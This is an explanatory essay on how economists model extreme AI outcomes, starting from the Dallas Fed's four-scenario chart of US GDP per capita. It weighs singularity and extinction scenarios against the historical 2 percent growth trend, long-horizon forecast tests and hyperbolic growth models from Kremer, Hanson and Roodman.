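# How economists model AI singularity and extinction, and how much weight these outcomes deserve against the historical growth trend

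## What do economists mean by an extreme AI scenario?

Economists usually forecast living standards by assuming that GDP per capita, the value of a country's yearly output divided by its population, will keep growing at about its average rate over many past decades. An extreme AI scenario is a future in which artificial intelligence breaks this trend entirely. The two that economists discuss are a singularity, in which machines improve so quickly that output per person climbs without any evident limit, and extinction, in which AI causes the death of all humans.

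Singularity and extinction both appear on one well-known chart. In June 2025, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's research department published it in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. The chart shows US GDP per capita from 1870 to 2024, followed by four scenarios to 2050. In the orange scenario, growth continues at the historical rate of about 1.9 percent a year. The green line runs just above the orange one because AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade. The red line rises steeply because machines become able to produce everything, which ends scarcity. The purple line falls to zero because machines turn malevolent and humans go extinct.

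Wynne and Derr think the green line is more reasonable. They see "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on the red or purple line, and they don't assign a probability to either.

### A chart with no model behind its extremes

Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* lists the Financial Times, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, among those who shared the chart. In July 2026, Byron Gilliam wondered in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* whether it was the greatest chart in the history of economics.

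Wynne and Derr did not model either extreme. They call both lines hypothetical and give no equation or data for them, so readers can learn nothing from the red line's steepness or the year in which the purple line falls. Thornhill nonetheless implied that the extremes had been modelled when he joked in *Who's right about AI*, a Financial Times column, that central banks rarely model the economic impact of human extinction. Gilliam also described the Dallas work as modelling.

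Sean Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, objects to including the lines at all. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, he calls them "stories with axes" and argues that a central bank lends its credibility to speculation when it prints them beside 150 years of real data. Richey is right that nobody calculated the lines, but Wynne and Derr labeled them as hypothetical and mentioned that economists have explored the implications of each. Their article also carries the usual disclaimer that its views are theirs and not the bank's. In November 2025 they added three links to earlier work. Economists have modeled both outcomes with equations and stated assumptions.

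At least one senior central bank official finds scenarios useful for thinking about AI. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) observed that predictions about AI and work run "from the utopian to the apocalyptic" and went through three cases: gradual adoption, a "jobless boom" and a stall. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on what the Federal Reserve needs to know about AI, goes further and calls scenarios "the only practical tool" when the possibilities run from a useful office assistant to a machine that outperforms everybody.

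These scenarios, though, include indicators an official could watch, such as unemployment or the share of working hours that AI assists. The chart's red and purple lines have no such indicators, which seems a better criticism of the chart than Richey's. Another criticism is that the chart has no path for a disappointing outcome. According to Moneywise, Reid would add a "damp squib", in which the AI bubble deflates and productivity barely rises.

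### How modest is the modest boost?

Suppose GDP per capita grows at 2.2 percent for ten years instead of 1.9. It ends up about 3 percent above trend, since (1.022 / 1.019)^10 = 1.03. If growth then returns to 1.9 percent, the 3 percent gap remains. The table shows the same calculation for other boosts, starting from a rounded $80,000 per person in 2024, with hours worked per person held constant so that productivity gains pass fully into income.

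| Boost to yearly growth, for ten years | Income above trend afterwards | Gap per person in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2% | $2,600 |
| 0.3 points | 3% | $3,900 |
| 1.5 points | 16% | $20,500 |
| 3.0 points | 34% | $43,900 |

Wynne and Derr put the gain at "a few thousand dollars" by 2050, which fits the second row.

Several reports give the boosted growth rate as 2.1 percent, including Thornhill and Moneywise, which cites a 0.3-point boost in the same sentence. Richey reads the boost as 0.2 points. Wynne and Derr give the boost as 0.3 points and never state a boosted rate, but adding 0.3 to the 1.9 percent trend makes 2.2. Rounding might explain the difference, since a trend of 1.86 and a boost of 0.27 would round to 1.9 and 0.3 but add up to 2.13. Even so, the 0.3-point boost is safer to quote.

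That number comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Wynne and Derr report the bank's range as 0.3 to 3.0 points a year, with a median of 1.5, and they chose the bottom of it. As the table shows, the middle of the range would have put the green line about $20,000 above trend, which would have been harder to describe as "not earth shattering".

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues built the range in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They used a database of tasks in about 900 US occupations and judged that AI could automate 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on the database's seven-level scale of difficulty. On those assumptions, AI could do about a quarter of current work. In this scenario, AI displaces 7 percent of workers, most of whom find slightly less productive jobs, and makes many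 of the rest more productive. Together, these effects add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years. That period begins only when about half of businesses have adopted AI, so it is not necessarily the next ten years.

The 1.5 is thus a baseline; the median of the nine results in the Goldman chart is 1.3. The 0.3 result assumes that AI never gets past difficulty level 2, for which Hatzius and colleagues give the example of skimming a short article for its main point. That assumption is false, because AI passed that level some time ago. Barr noted in February 2026 that models had met or surpassed human performance on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions.

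The figure could still turn out about right for other reasons, such as slow adoption. If the gains take 30 years to arrive instead of ten, the Goldman baseline falls to 0.5 points. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts a boost to US growth of 0.4 points by 2034. Some economists expect less than the green line. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* reports that Daron Acemoglu of MIT projects a productivity gain of 0.71 percent over the decade. That is about a quarter of the total gain from Wynne and Derr's boost. The same article finds published forecasts of AI's addition to yearly growth ranging from 0.1 percent to 30 percent.

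### What GDP per capita leaves out

A country of 100 people that produces $8 million of goods and services in a year has a GDP per capita of $80,000. The figure would be the same whether each person received $80,000 or one person owned all the machines and received all $8 million. GDP per capita also leaves out most of what people do not pay for, including unpaid work at home and free web searches.

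AI may widen the gap between output as recorded in statistics and output measured in more physical terms. The newsletter Import AI reports an estimate that the quality-adjusted output of the US AI sector grew by roughly 2,270 percent in 2025, while conventional statistics showed slow growth. The adjustment combines growth in computing capacity with the falling cost of training models and of getting a given level of performance from them. The estimate does not measure how much better off people are as a result.

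GDP per capita hardly works as a measure of extinction. If machines kept producing while people died, it would rise, because fewer people would share the output. If nobody were left, calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The purple line falls to zero by convention, because there is no standard of living when nobody is alive.

### Compounding, production and the value of more

Growth compounds because each year's increase comes on top of the last. At 1.9 percent a year, income doubles in about 37 years and multiplies roughly eighteenfold over the 154 years from 1870 to 2024. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, though the estimate is a little low at high rates. At 15 percent it gives 4.7 years, but the exact answer is just under five.

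To explain where growth comes from, economists use a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. A standard one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1, often about one third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it by only 26 percent when α is one third, because the same workers now have to tend twice the equipment.

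The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity, or TFP. It covers whatever raises output without more capital or labour, above all better technology. Economists measure TFP growth as the output growth that capital and labour don't account for. Suppose output grows by 2.5 percent in a year, while capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 0.75 percent. Capital accounts for one third of 3, or 1 percentage point, and labour for two thirds of 0.75, or 0.5 points. The other 1 point is TFP growth.

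Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew faster in that example, by about 1.75 percent, because each worker also had more capital to work with. The two measures are easy to confuse in AI forecasts. Barr cites a study that estimates AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.3 to 0.9 points a year. The Goldman range also starts at 0.3, but it is for labour productivity.

The production function also shows why some people expect AI to raise growth more than earlier inventions did. Labour normally grows no faster than the population. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize whom Thornhill quotes, argues that AI "effectively turns labour into a type of capital", which firms can build more of. If he is right, an economy could keep doubling K and L together, and growth would no longer be limited as it is when only K increases.

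The value of extra output depends on how much people already consume, since a thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists use a number called risk aversion, γ, to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At consumption c, one more dollar is worth 1/c^γ. Doubling a person's consumption therefore halves the value of the next dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

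For the red line, this means that when γ is 2, infinite income would be worth only twice as much to a person as the first doubling, because the gains from rising consumption add up to a finite total. When γ is 1 or less, the total has no limit, and each doubling is worth at least as much as the one before.

### Fast growth, explosive growth and a singularity

"Singularity" has several meanings. Wynne and Derr use it to mean AI overtaking human intelligence, followed by rapid and unpredictable economic change. In his 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses it to mean "a period of extremely rapid growth". In growth theory, it has the stricter meaning of output reaching infinity at a finite date.

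Exponential growth has a constant yearly rate, so output stays finite at every date, however high the rate. In explosive growth, the rate itself keeps rising, though some authors instead call any growth above 30 percent a year explosive. Explosive growth doesn't always lead to a singularity, where output becomes infinite at a finite date, but it does if the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Suppose an economy grows at 2 percent a year when its output is 1, at 4 percent when its output is 2, and so on. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit within 50 years. If Y is output and t is time in years, then dY/dt = 0.02 × Y², and the solution is Y = 1 / (1 − 0.02t), which has no finite value at t = 50.

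The table compares four paths that all start from 1. On the explosive path, the growth rate starts at 2 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year.

| | Year 25 | Year 40 | Year 49 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Constant 15% | 33 | 268 | 942 | 1,084 |
| Explosive, no singularity | 2.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Singularity | 2.0 | 5.0 | 50 | infinite |

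Most AI scenarios labelled "extreme" belong in the second row. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, model a case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15 percent a year. The research organisation RAND compares an economy where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. It finds that annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher when AI can replace people, and treats this as an upper bound.

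Clark said at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October 2026 that "the singularity is here". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that he accompanied this claim with a figure of $44 trillion for the US economy in 2030, up from about $31 trillion, which would be astonishing but finite growth.

A high growth rate is also poor evidence that a singularity is coming. In the table, the path that ends in infinity is below the explosive path at year 25, level with it at year 40, and still far below the 15 percent path at year 49. To tell these paths apart, an economist has to know whether growth speeds up as output rises, and by how much.

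## Why anchor a forecast of living standards to the historical growth rate?

In the United States, growth has hardly sped up as income has risen. Charles Jones documents in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015) that GDP per capita rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars). If the growth rate had risen in proportion to income, as it does in the simplest equation for a singularity, it would have climbed from about 2 percent a year to more than 30 percent. Instead, it stayed close to 2 percent, which is the main reason economists start from the trend when they forecast living standards.

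Most recessions barely show on a long-run chart of US income. The Great Depression does, because income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years. But by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak, and a decade later the economy was growing steadily again. Jones gives these averages:

| Period | Yearly growth of US GDP per capita |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% |
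| 1995–2001 | 2.55% |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72% |

Growth averaged 2.03 percent a year from 1870 to 2007. The 1.9 percent that Wynne and Derr use runs to 2024, so it includes the financial crisis and the slow growth that followed. Starting from $80,000 in 2024, a forecast that uses 2 percent is about $3,400 higher in 2050 than one that uses 1.9 percent, which is nearly as much as the roughly $3,900 that Wynne and Derr's AI boost adds.

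### "Business as usual"

Since 1870 Americans have adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Economists call inventions like electricity general-purpose technologies, because they spread through most of the economy and lead to further inventions. None of these five technologies moved the growth rate far from 2 percent for long, although a forecaster could reasonably have expected each one to raise it.

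*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) bases its "business as usual" scenario on this fact. An invention raises growth only while it spreads. Once every factory has electric motors, installing them adds nothing more. Meanwhile, new ideas get harder to find, so an economy with only the steam engine would have slowed down long ago. On this view, the great inventions kept growth from falling, and AI may be the next one, sustaining 2 percent growth for a few more decades.

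Wynne and Derr give much the same reason for the orange line on their chart, so the line is not a forecast in which AI fails. The argument also creates a problem for their green line, which adds the AI boost to the trend. If growth without AI would slow to 1.6 percent, a boost of 0.3 points would only bring it back to 1.9. Adding the boost to 1.9 assumes that something other than AI will keep the old trend going.

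Computers are the best example of why to anchor a growth forecast to the historical rate. On the blog Conversable Economist, the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* asks what people in 1970 would have predicted if they had known that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper in half a century. Many would surely have forecast a surge in growth. But growth was slower in the two decades after 1973 than in the two before, so knowing the future of the technology would have made their forecasts worse.

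This argument has a gap, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without electricity. Perhaps each invention kept growth from slowing, or perhaps each mattered less than people think and growth would have held steady without it. Both explanations fit a straight line, but they have different implications for a technology that turns out to be bigger than electricity.

### How well has extrapolation worked?

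Imagine an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to US income since 1880 and extends it to 1987. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, carried out this exercise and found that the forecast was only about 5 percent too high. That is about three years' worth of growth after 58 years, from someone who knew nothing of the Depression, the Second World War or the computer. (The same economist would have looked foolish in 1933, when income was roughly a quarter below the line.)

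The result is less impressive on later data. Jones's 1995 paper reports average growth of 1.81 percent from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. The 2015 paper reports 1.76 percent up to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. The extra 20 years can't explain the change, because growth would have had to average about 3.6 percent in those years, and it was much lower. The historical estimates themselves must differ. Based on the newer estimates, an economist who extended the pre-1929 growth rate would have underestimated 2007 income by about 30 percent.

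So the 5 percent error was partly luck. But even the larger miss comes from a growth rate that was wrong by only half a percentage point. An error that size matters a great deal for a pension fund, but it is tiny compared with the difference between the trend and a singularity.

Yearly growth also varies so much that a century of data gives only a rough estimate of the average. Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987 and found that the growth rate had risen by about 0.1 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for that change was −1.69 to +1.88 points, so the test could not rule out that the growth rate had doubled.

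One forecast for one country is weak evidence. Lunsford and West (2024) ran a much broader test in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, using data that include about 150 years of growth in GDP per capita for 17 countries. They fitted simple models to the years up to 1918, forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward one year at a time and repeated the process until the data ran out. For each forecast, they calculated an interval that should contain the actual outcome 68 percent of the time and counted how often it did.

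A model in which growth and similar variables drift back to their past averages did reasonably well at forecasting them 10 and 25 years ahead. At 25 years, half of its success rates lay between 53 and 78 percent. At 50 years, none of the six models was reliable. The Dallas chart extends 26 years past its last data point, which is about the longest horizon over which these methods have a decent record.

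Extrapolation is riskier when the recent trend is unusually fast. Japan's annual growth rate averaged about 4 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929, but it fell by nearly 0.2 points a year after 1950. Growth also slowed in Germany, Italy, France and Austria during those decades. Jones attributes this to the war, which had destroyed so much equipment and so many buildings that new ones were very productive at first and became less so as rebuilding continued.

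An AI boom might fade too, and a few years of fast growth would be a poor basis for a forecast to 2050. But the comparison with Japan is limited because, unlike rebuilding, research speeded up by machines would have no obvious end date.

### Statistical forecasts for 50 and 100 years

Governments need very long-term growth forecasts to estimate the damage from carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. The US government first used five scenarios based on judgment. *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) instead estimates a statistical model, using data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017.

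They began by smoothing each country's record to remove ups and downs shorter than about 15 years, such as ordinary recessions. They then split what was left into two parts:

y = f + c

where y is the logarithm of a country's GDP per capita, f is a worldwide component that closely follows the average of the rich countries, and c is the country's own distance from it. The growth rate of f can drift over time. The gap c tends to return to a long-run average, but extremely slowly: for the United States, half of a typical deviation would remain after about 400 years. Finally, they simulated many possible futures, allowing both for new shocks and for uncertainty about the model's parameters.

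The middle forecast for f is growth of 1.9 percent a year over the next century, almost exactly the trend. For the United States, the model gives a two-in-three chance that growth will average between 0.6 and 2.7 percent a year over 50 years. At those rates, an income of $80,000 would grow to between about $108,000 and about $303,000. Over 100 years the interval is 0.7 to 2.6 percent, and income would rise between 2-fold and 13-fold. Across the countries in the sample, the 50-year intervals with 90 percent coverage are typically 5 percentage points wide.

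Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus reached a similar result in 2018 by surveying economists and running a statistical model. Their median forecast was that world GDP per capita would grow about 2.1 percent a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Over 90 years, growth one standard deviation above the median would make the world 17 times richer, while growth one standard deviation below it would make the world only about two and a half times richer. Lunsford and West point out that Christensen and his co-authors did not check their ranges against past outcomes.

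These intervals exclude a singularity and even much smaller accelerations. If the US economy grew at 1.9 percent for most of the next 50 years but had a burst of 15 percent growth, the rate in the Anthropic Institute scenario, a burst of little more than three years would push the 50-year average above 2.7 percent, the top of the two-in-three range. A burst of about nine years would push it above 4 percent, roughly the top of an interval 5 points wide.

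The model of Müller and colleagues uses the logarithm of income and bell-shaped random shocks. Neither infinite income nor zero income has a finite logarithm, so both had a probability of zero before anyone entered any data. The model's forecasts are therefore not evidence that a singularity won't happen.

The model does let future growth stray from 1.9 percent, but how far depends heavily on how much drift it allows in the growth rate of f. Müller and colleagues had to start by assuming an amount of drift, and 118 years of data barely changed that assumption. When they assumed more drift, the intervals widened and the middle forecast fell. The width of the intervals therefore partly reflects the economists' judgment, and a reader who expects AI to change growth more than past inventions did has no reason to accept that judgment.

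Müller and colleagues tested the model on past data, and it did only moderately well. Using data up to 1977, it was too optimistic, and about half of the countries did so badly relative to the worldwide component that they landed in the bottom quarter of their forecast range. Using data up to 1987 or 1997, it was reasonably accurate.

### Official baselines are already below the trend

Government agencies mostly forecast total GDP, which grows faster than GDP per capita when the population is rising. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the typical forecast by US government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. (The people they surveyed themselves expected about 2.5 percent.)

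Unless the population shrinks, 1.7 percent growth in total output means at most 1.7 percent growth per person. If the population grew by 0.3 percent a year, GDP per capita would grow by 1.4 percent and reach about $115,000 in 2050. The historical trend, the orange line on the Dallas chart, reaches $130,500. It is therefore somewhat optimistic by official standards, even though it appears on the chart as the case where nothing changes.

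Institutions disagree about how much AI should add to a baseline forecast. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania forecasting group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. They contrast this with an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points to yearly labour productivity growth for ten years in the most exposed countries. After a decade, productivity there would be 4 to 14 percent higher than it would otherwise be. Either effect would change the trend only modestly.

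Some official forecasts extend much further into the future than the evidence for the method supports. The US Social Security Administration projects 75 years ahead, three times the longest horizon at which Lunsford and West found any of their models to be reliable. It publishes a central projection along with high-cost and low-cost alternatives.

### Is the United States a lucky case?

Average US growth of about 2 percent a year is fairly typical, though US growth has been unusually steady. In the data of Müller and colleagues, the median country grew by 2.1 percent a year, and the rich countries as a group became nine times richer between 1900 and 2017, which is growth of about 1.9 percent a year. The US record is a poorer guide to how steady growth will be, because people who cite it have picked the country that became the world's leading economy. A forecaster in 1900 could not have been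 sure of picking the same one, and might have chosen a country that later collapsed.

Other countries have grown much less steadily. Argentina's income rose and fell several times, and Liberia became so poor that, under the model, its income could still be below its 1960s level 50 years from now. Even among rich countries, Jones found in 1995 that six of the 14 he compared with the United States had a significant upward shift in growth after the Second World War. A forecaster who takes this objection seriously should keep 2 percent as the central guess and allow for a wider range of outcomes than the US chart suggests.

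### The slowdown

Another objection is that growth has been slowing since the early 1970s, so an average that reaches back to 1870 is out of date. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) concedes that a constant trend is "only an approximation". *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) reports a more recent slowdown in US private business, where total factor productivity grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022.

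The popular explanation that official statistics miss the value of free services such as web search can't fully account for the slowdown. Manufacturing slowed even more, from 1.6 percent a year to 0.4, although economists regard its output as the easiest to measure.

Using only recent years can also mislead. In 1995, a forecaster relying on the previous two decades would have predicted 1.8 percent growth, just before six years of growth at more than 2.5 percent. A forecast based on those six years would then have been too optimistic. Forecasts of total US output have gone through similar swings. Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts* reports that the outlook improved between 1955 and 1970, lost roughly all of that gain by 1985, hardly changed until 2000 and then got much worse.

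Using a long average keeps forecasters from overreacting to a good or bad decade, but their forecast will be too high if growth has slowed for lasting reasons, and there is evidence that it has.

### What kept growth at 2 percent

Income grew at a constant rate while the effort behind that growth increased. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, a steady 35 percent a year. But Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, including Jones, found in 2020 that each doubling took 18 times as many researchers by the end of that period as at the start. Effort also rose in the wider US economy, where investment in research, software and entertainment went from about 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent.

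Jones divides the 2 percent growth since the 1950s into its sources, while warning that the split is less certain than the numbers make it look:

| Source of growth | Points per year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of effort going into research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Growing population, and so more researchers | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

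Most of these sources of growth cannot last forever. The share of people who work and the share of workers who do research cannot rise above 100 percent. The education gains have nearly stopped already. Losing them alone would cut growth to 1.5 percent and leave income in 2050 about $16,000 lower than at 2 percent. That loss is four times as big as the gain from Wynne and Derr's AI boost. If population growth were the only source left, adding 0.3 percentage points a year, income would take about 230 years to double. That contribution would also disappear if the population stopped growing, which Jones thinks is quite possible for the world as a whole.

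Other forces could make up for some of this. Jones expects China and India to supply many more researchers, and sees a lot of wasted talent elsewhere. For example, only 12 percent of US inventors were women in 2020, up from 4 percent in 1976. Still, this is the most serious objection to the anchor so far. Growth was steady because research effort kept increasing as ideas got harder to find, and nothing guarantees that this balance will last.

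AI could upset that balance in the other direction. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* offers a theory for why growth has been steady since about 1900. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, more output would again lead to more researchers, because companies could build more AI systems.

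The historical growth trend contains no information about its own causes, so it can't be used to predict how automating research would change growth. Supporters of the anchor reasonably reply that earlier inventions, from better laboratory instruments to the computer, also took over parts of research, and growth did not speed up. The disagreement is about whether automating nearly all research would be different from automating some of it, and nobody has any data on that.

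In the talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones admitted to a bias toward the pessimistic view after a career spent studying steady 2 percent growth, but he was persuaded that AI could break that pattern within 25 years, though not necessarily within five. In 2026 he called faster growth "distinctly possible". Growth has broken from its past trend at least once before. It was so slow before the nineteenth century that a forecaster who extrapolated it would have missed the whole 2 percent era.

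## Does a longer historical record point to acceleration instead?

If the record starts in 10,000 BC instead of 1870, growth no longer looks steady. The world economy probably took thousands of years to double in the Stone Age, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. On this reading, a bigger economy grows faster, and the steady growth of the last 150 years is the exception.

The long record mostly measures total output or population, not living standards. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates that put average world income at $467 a year in AD 1 and $566 in 1500 (in 1990 dollars). World output roughly tripled over those centuries, mainly because the population grew.

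### Infinite population by Friday the 13th

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve is a hyperbola, so each time the years remaining halve, the population roughly doubles. It reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, which is a Friday. The three were presumably joking about the date, but their curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7 percent.

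The formula even worked as a forecast for a while. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. After that, population fell far below it. The formula gives nearly 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) offers an economic explanation for the curve. Inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. When land is scarce and most people live near subsistence, better technology produces more food, which supports more people. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, just as the growth rate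 of output is proportional to output in the simplest equation for a singularity.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to 1 million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The table compares this relationship with his data, in which each growth rate is the average over the years until the next estimate.

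| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth | Growth by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

In every row up to 1960, the rule is off by less than a factor of two, even though the growth rate rises more than thirtyfold.

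He also had a cleverer test, based on the rising seas that separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another around 10,000 BC. Larger regions would have started with more people, so they should have invented more. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking of the five regions exactly matches their order by land area, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance.

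Still, five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. When Kremer fitted his equation to the Old World, it predicted a population density for the Americas only about a sixth of his estimate.

Kremer's fuller model also explains why the pattern ended. Technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise above subsistence. Richer families have fewer children, and population growth slows without famine or collapse. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the plain-language companion to his paper, Roodman dates the peak in population growth to 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and notes that the rate has since halved. The Slate Star Codex blog post *1960* (2019) shows the same pattern in world output. The time the economy needed to double had been falling along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century.

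So the best-known economic model of hyperbolic growth already contains a reason for it to stop.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

Robin Hanson thinks a smooth curve is the wrong shape. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes world output since 2 million BC as three eras, each with its own constant growth rate:

| Era | Doubling time | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|
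| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

This version missed the data by 1.7 percent on average. The best-fitting hyperbola missed by 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

Growth that comes in jumps could still speed up dramatically. Hanson calculated that if the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the economy would start doubling about every two weeks. (A later version, Hanson (2000), shortened this to days.) He thought the jump could happen within a century, but he was extrapolating from two or three earlier jumps, and the timing already looked doubtful. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. The model also has the economy approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12 percent a year, whereas the latest doubling took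 19 years.

Roodman, who was then at Open Philanthropy (the funder now called Coefficient Giving), went back to a single curve and added chance to it. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s reflects how much output people reinvest and how well, and δ is usually a small loss from wear and forgetting. Everything depends on B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and output can reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data since 10,000 BC. At that value, doubling output raises the first term by 46 percent.

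Starting from 2019, Roodman got a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that an explosion would never come was about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make one merely possible. Other versions of the data moved the median to between 2041 and 2060.

The 10^69 figure isn't credible, because it assumes that one equation with fixed parameters has governed the economy for 12,000 years and always will. Roodman's own tests count against that assumption. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated many possible futures. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. The same test gave similar results for 1870 and 1913, while all four data points since 1990 were low in the simulated range. The 19th century looks like a real break, and recent growth has been too slow for the model. Roodman's fitted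 curve has output growing by more than 6 percent a year by 2019, but actual growth had averaged less than 4 percent since 2000.

Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite either. He reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might shoot up or collapse. When he added natural resources to a related model, the boom used them up and output crashed.

### How good are the ancient numbers?

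Many of these figures are little better than guesses. Garfinkel (*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, 2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found very little support for the claim that growth rose in proportion to output before the Industrial Revolution, and the best archaeological data, if anything, slightly contradicted it. He concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

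The major studies share sources, so they don't confirm one another much. Kremer and Roodman both rely on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population figures to build a million-year series for world output, which Hanson then used. Even Angus Maddison's standard history of world income relies heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

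An error in a single population estimate could make growth appear to accelerate. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the rates would be 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and growth would have slowed. That population is 50 percent higher than Kremer's, and one widely used database puts the uncertainty for that date at plus or minus 75 percent.

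In defense of acceleration, Kremer argued that the atlas's compilers believed in sudden jumps followed by plateaus, so any bias they had should have hidden a smooth acceleration. Roodman lowered all the old figures in line with their uncertainty, then raised them all, and the explosion date moved only between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors in the same direction across all the old figures matter little, but it doesn't show how much a bad estimate for a single historical date would matter.

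In a comment on Garfinkel's review, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 may be worthless. But he pointed out that growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with three separate eras fits this period terribly. That model has more parameters, so it should fit better.

Roodman objected in the comments on the review that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, when growth explodes for any B above zero. But he conceded that growth may have accelerated in bursts, and that the bursts may all be over.

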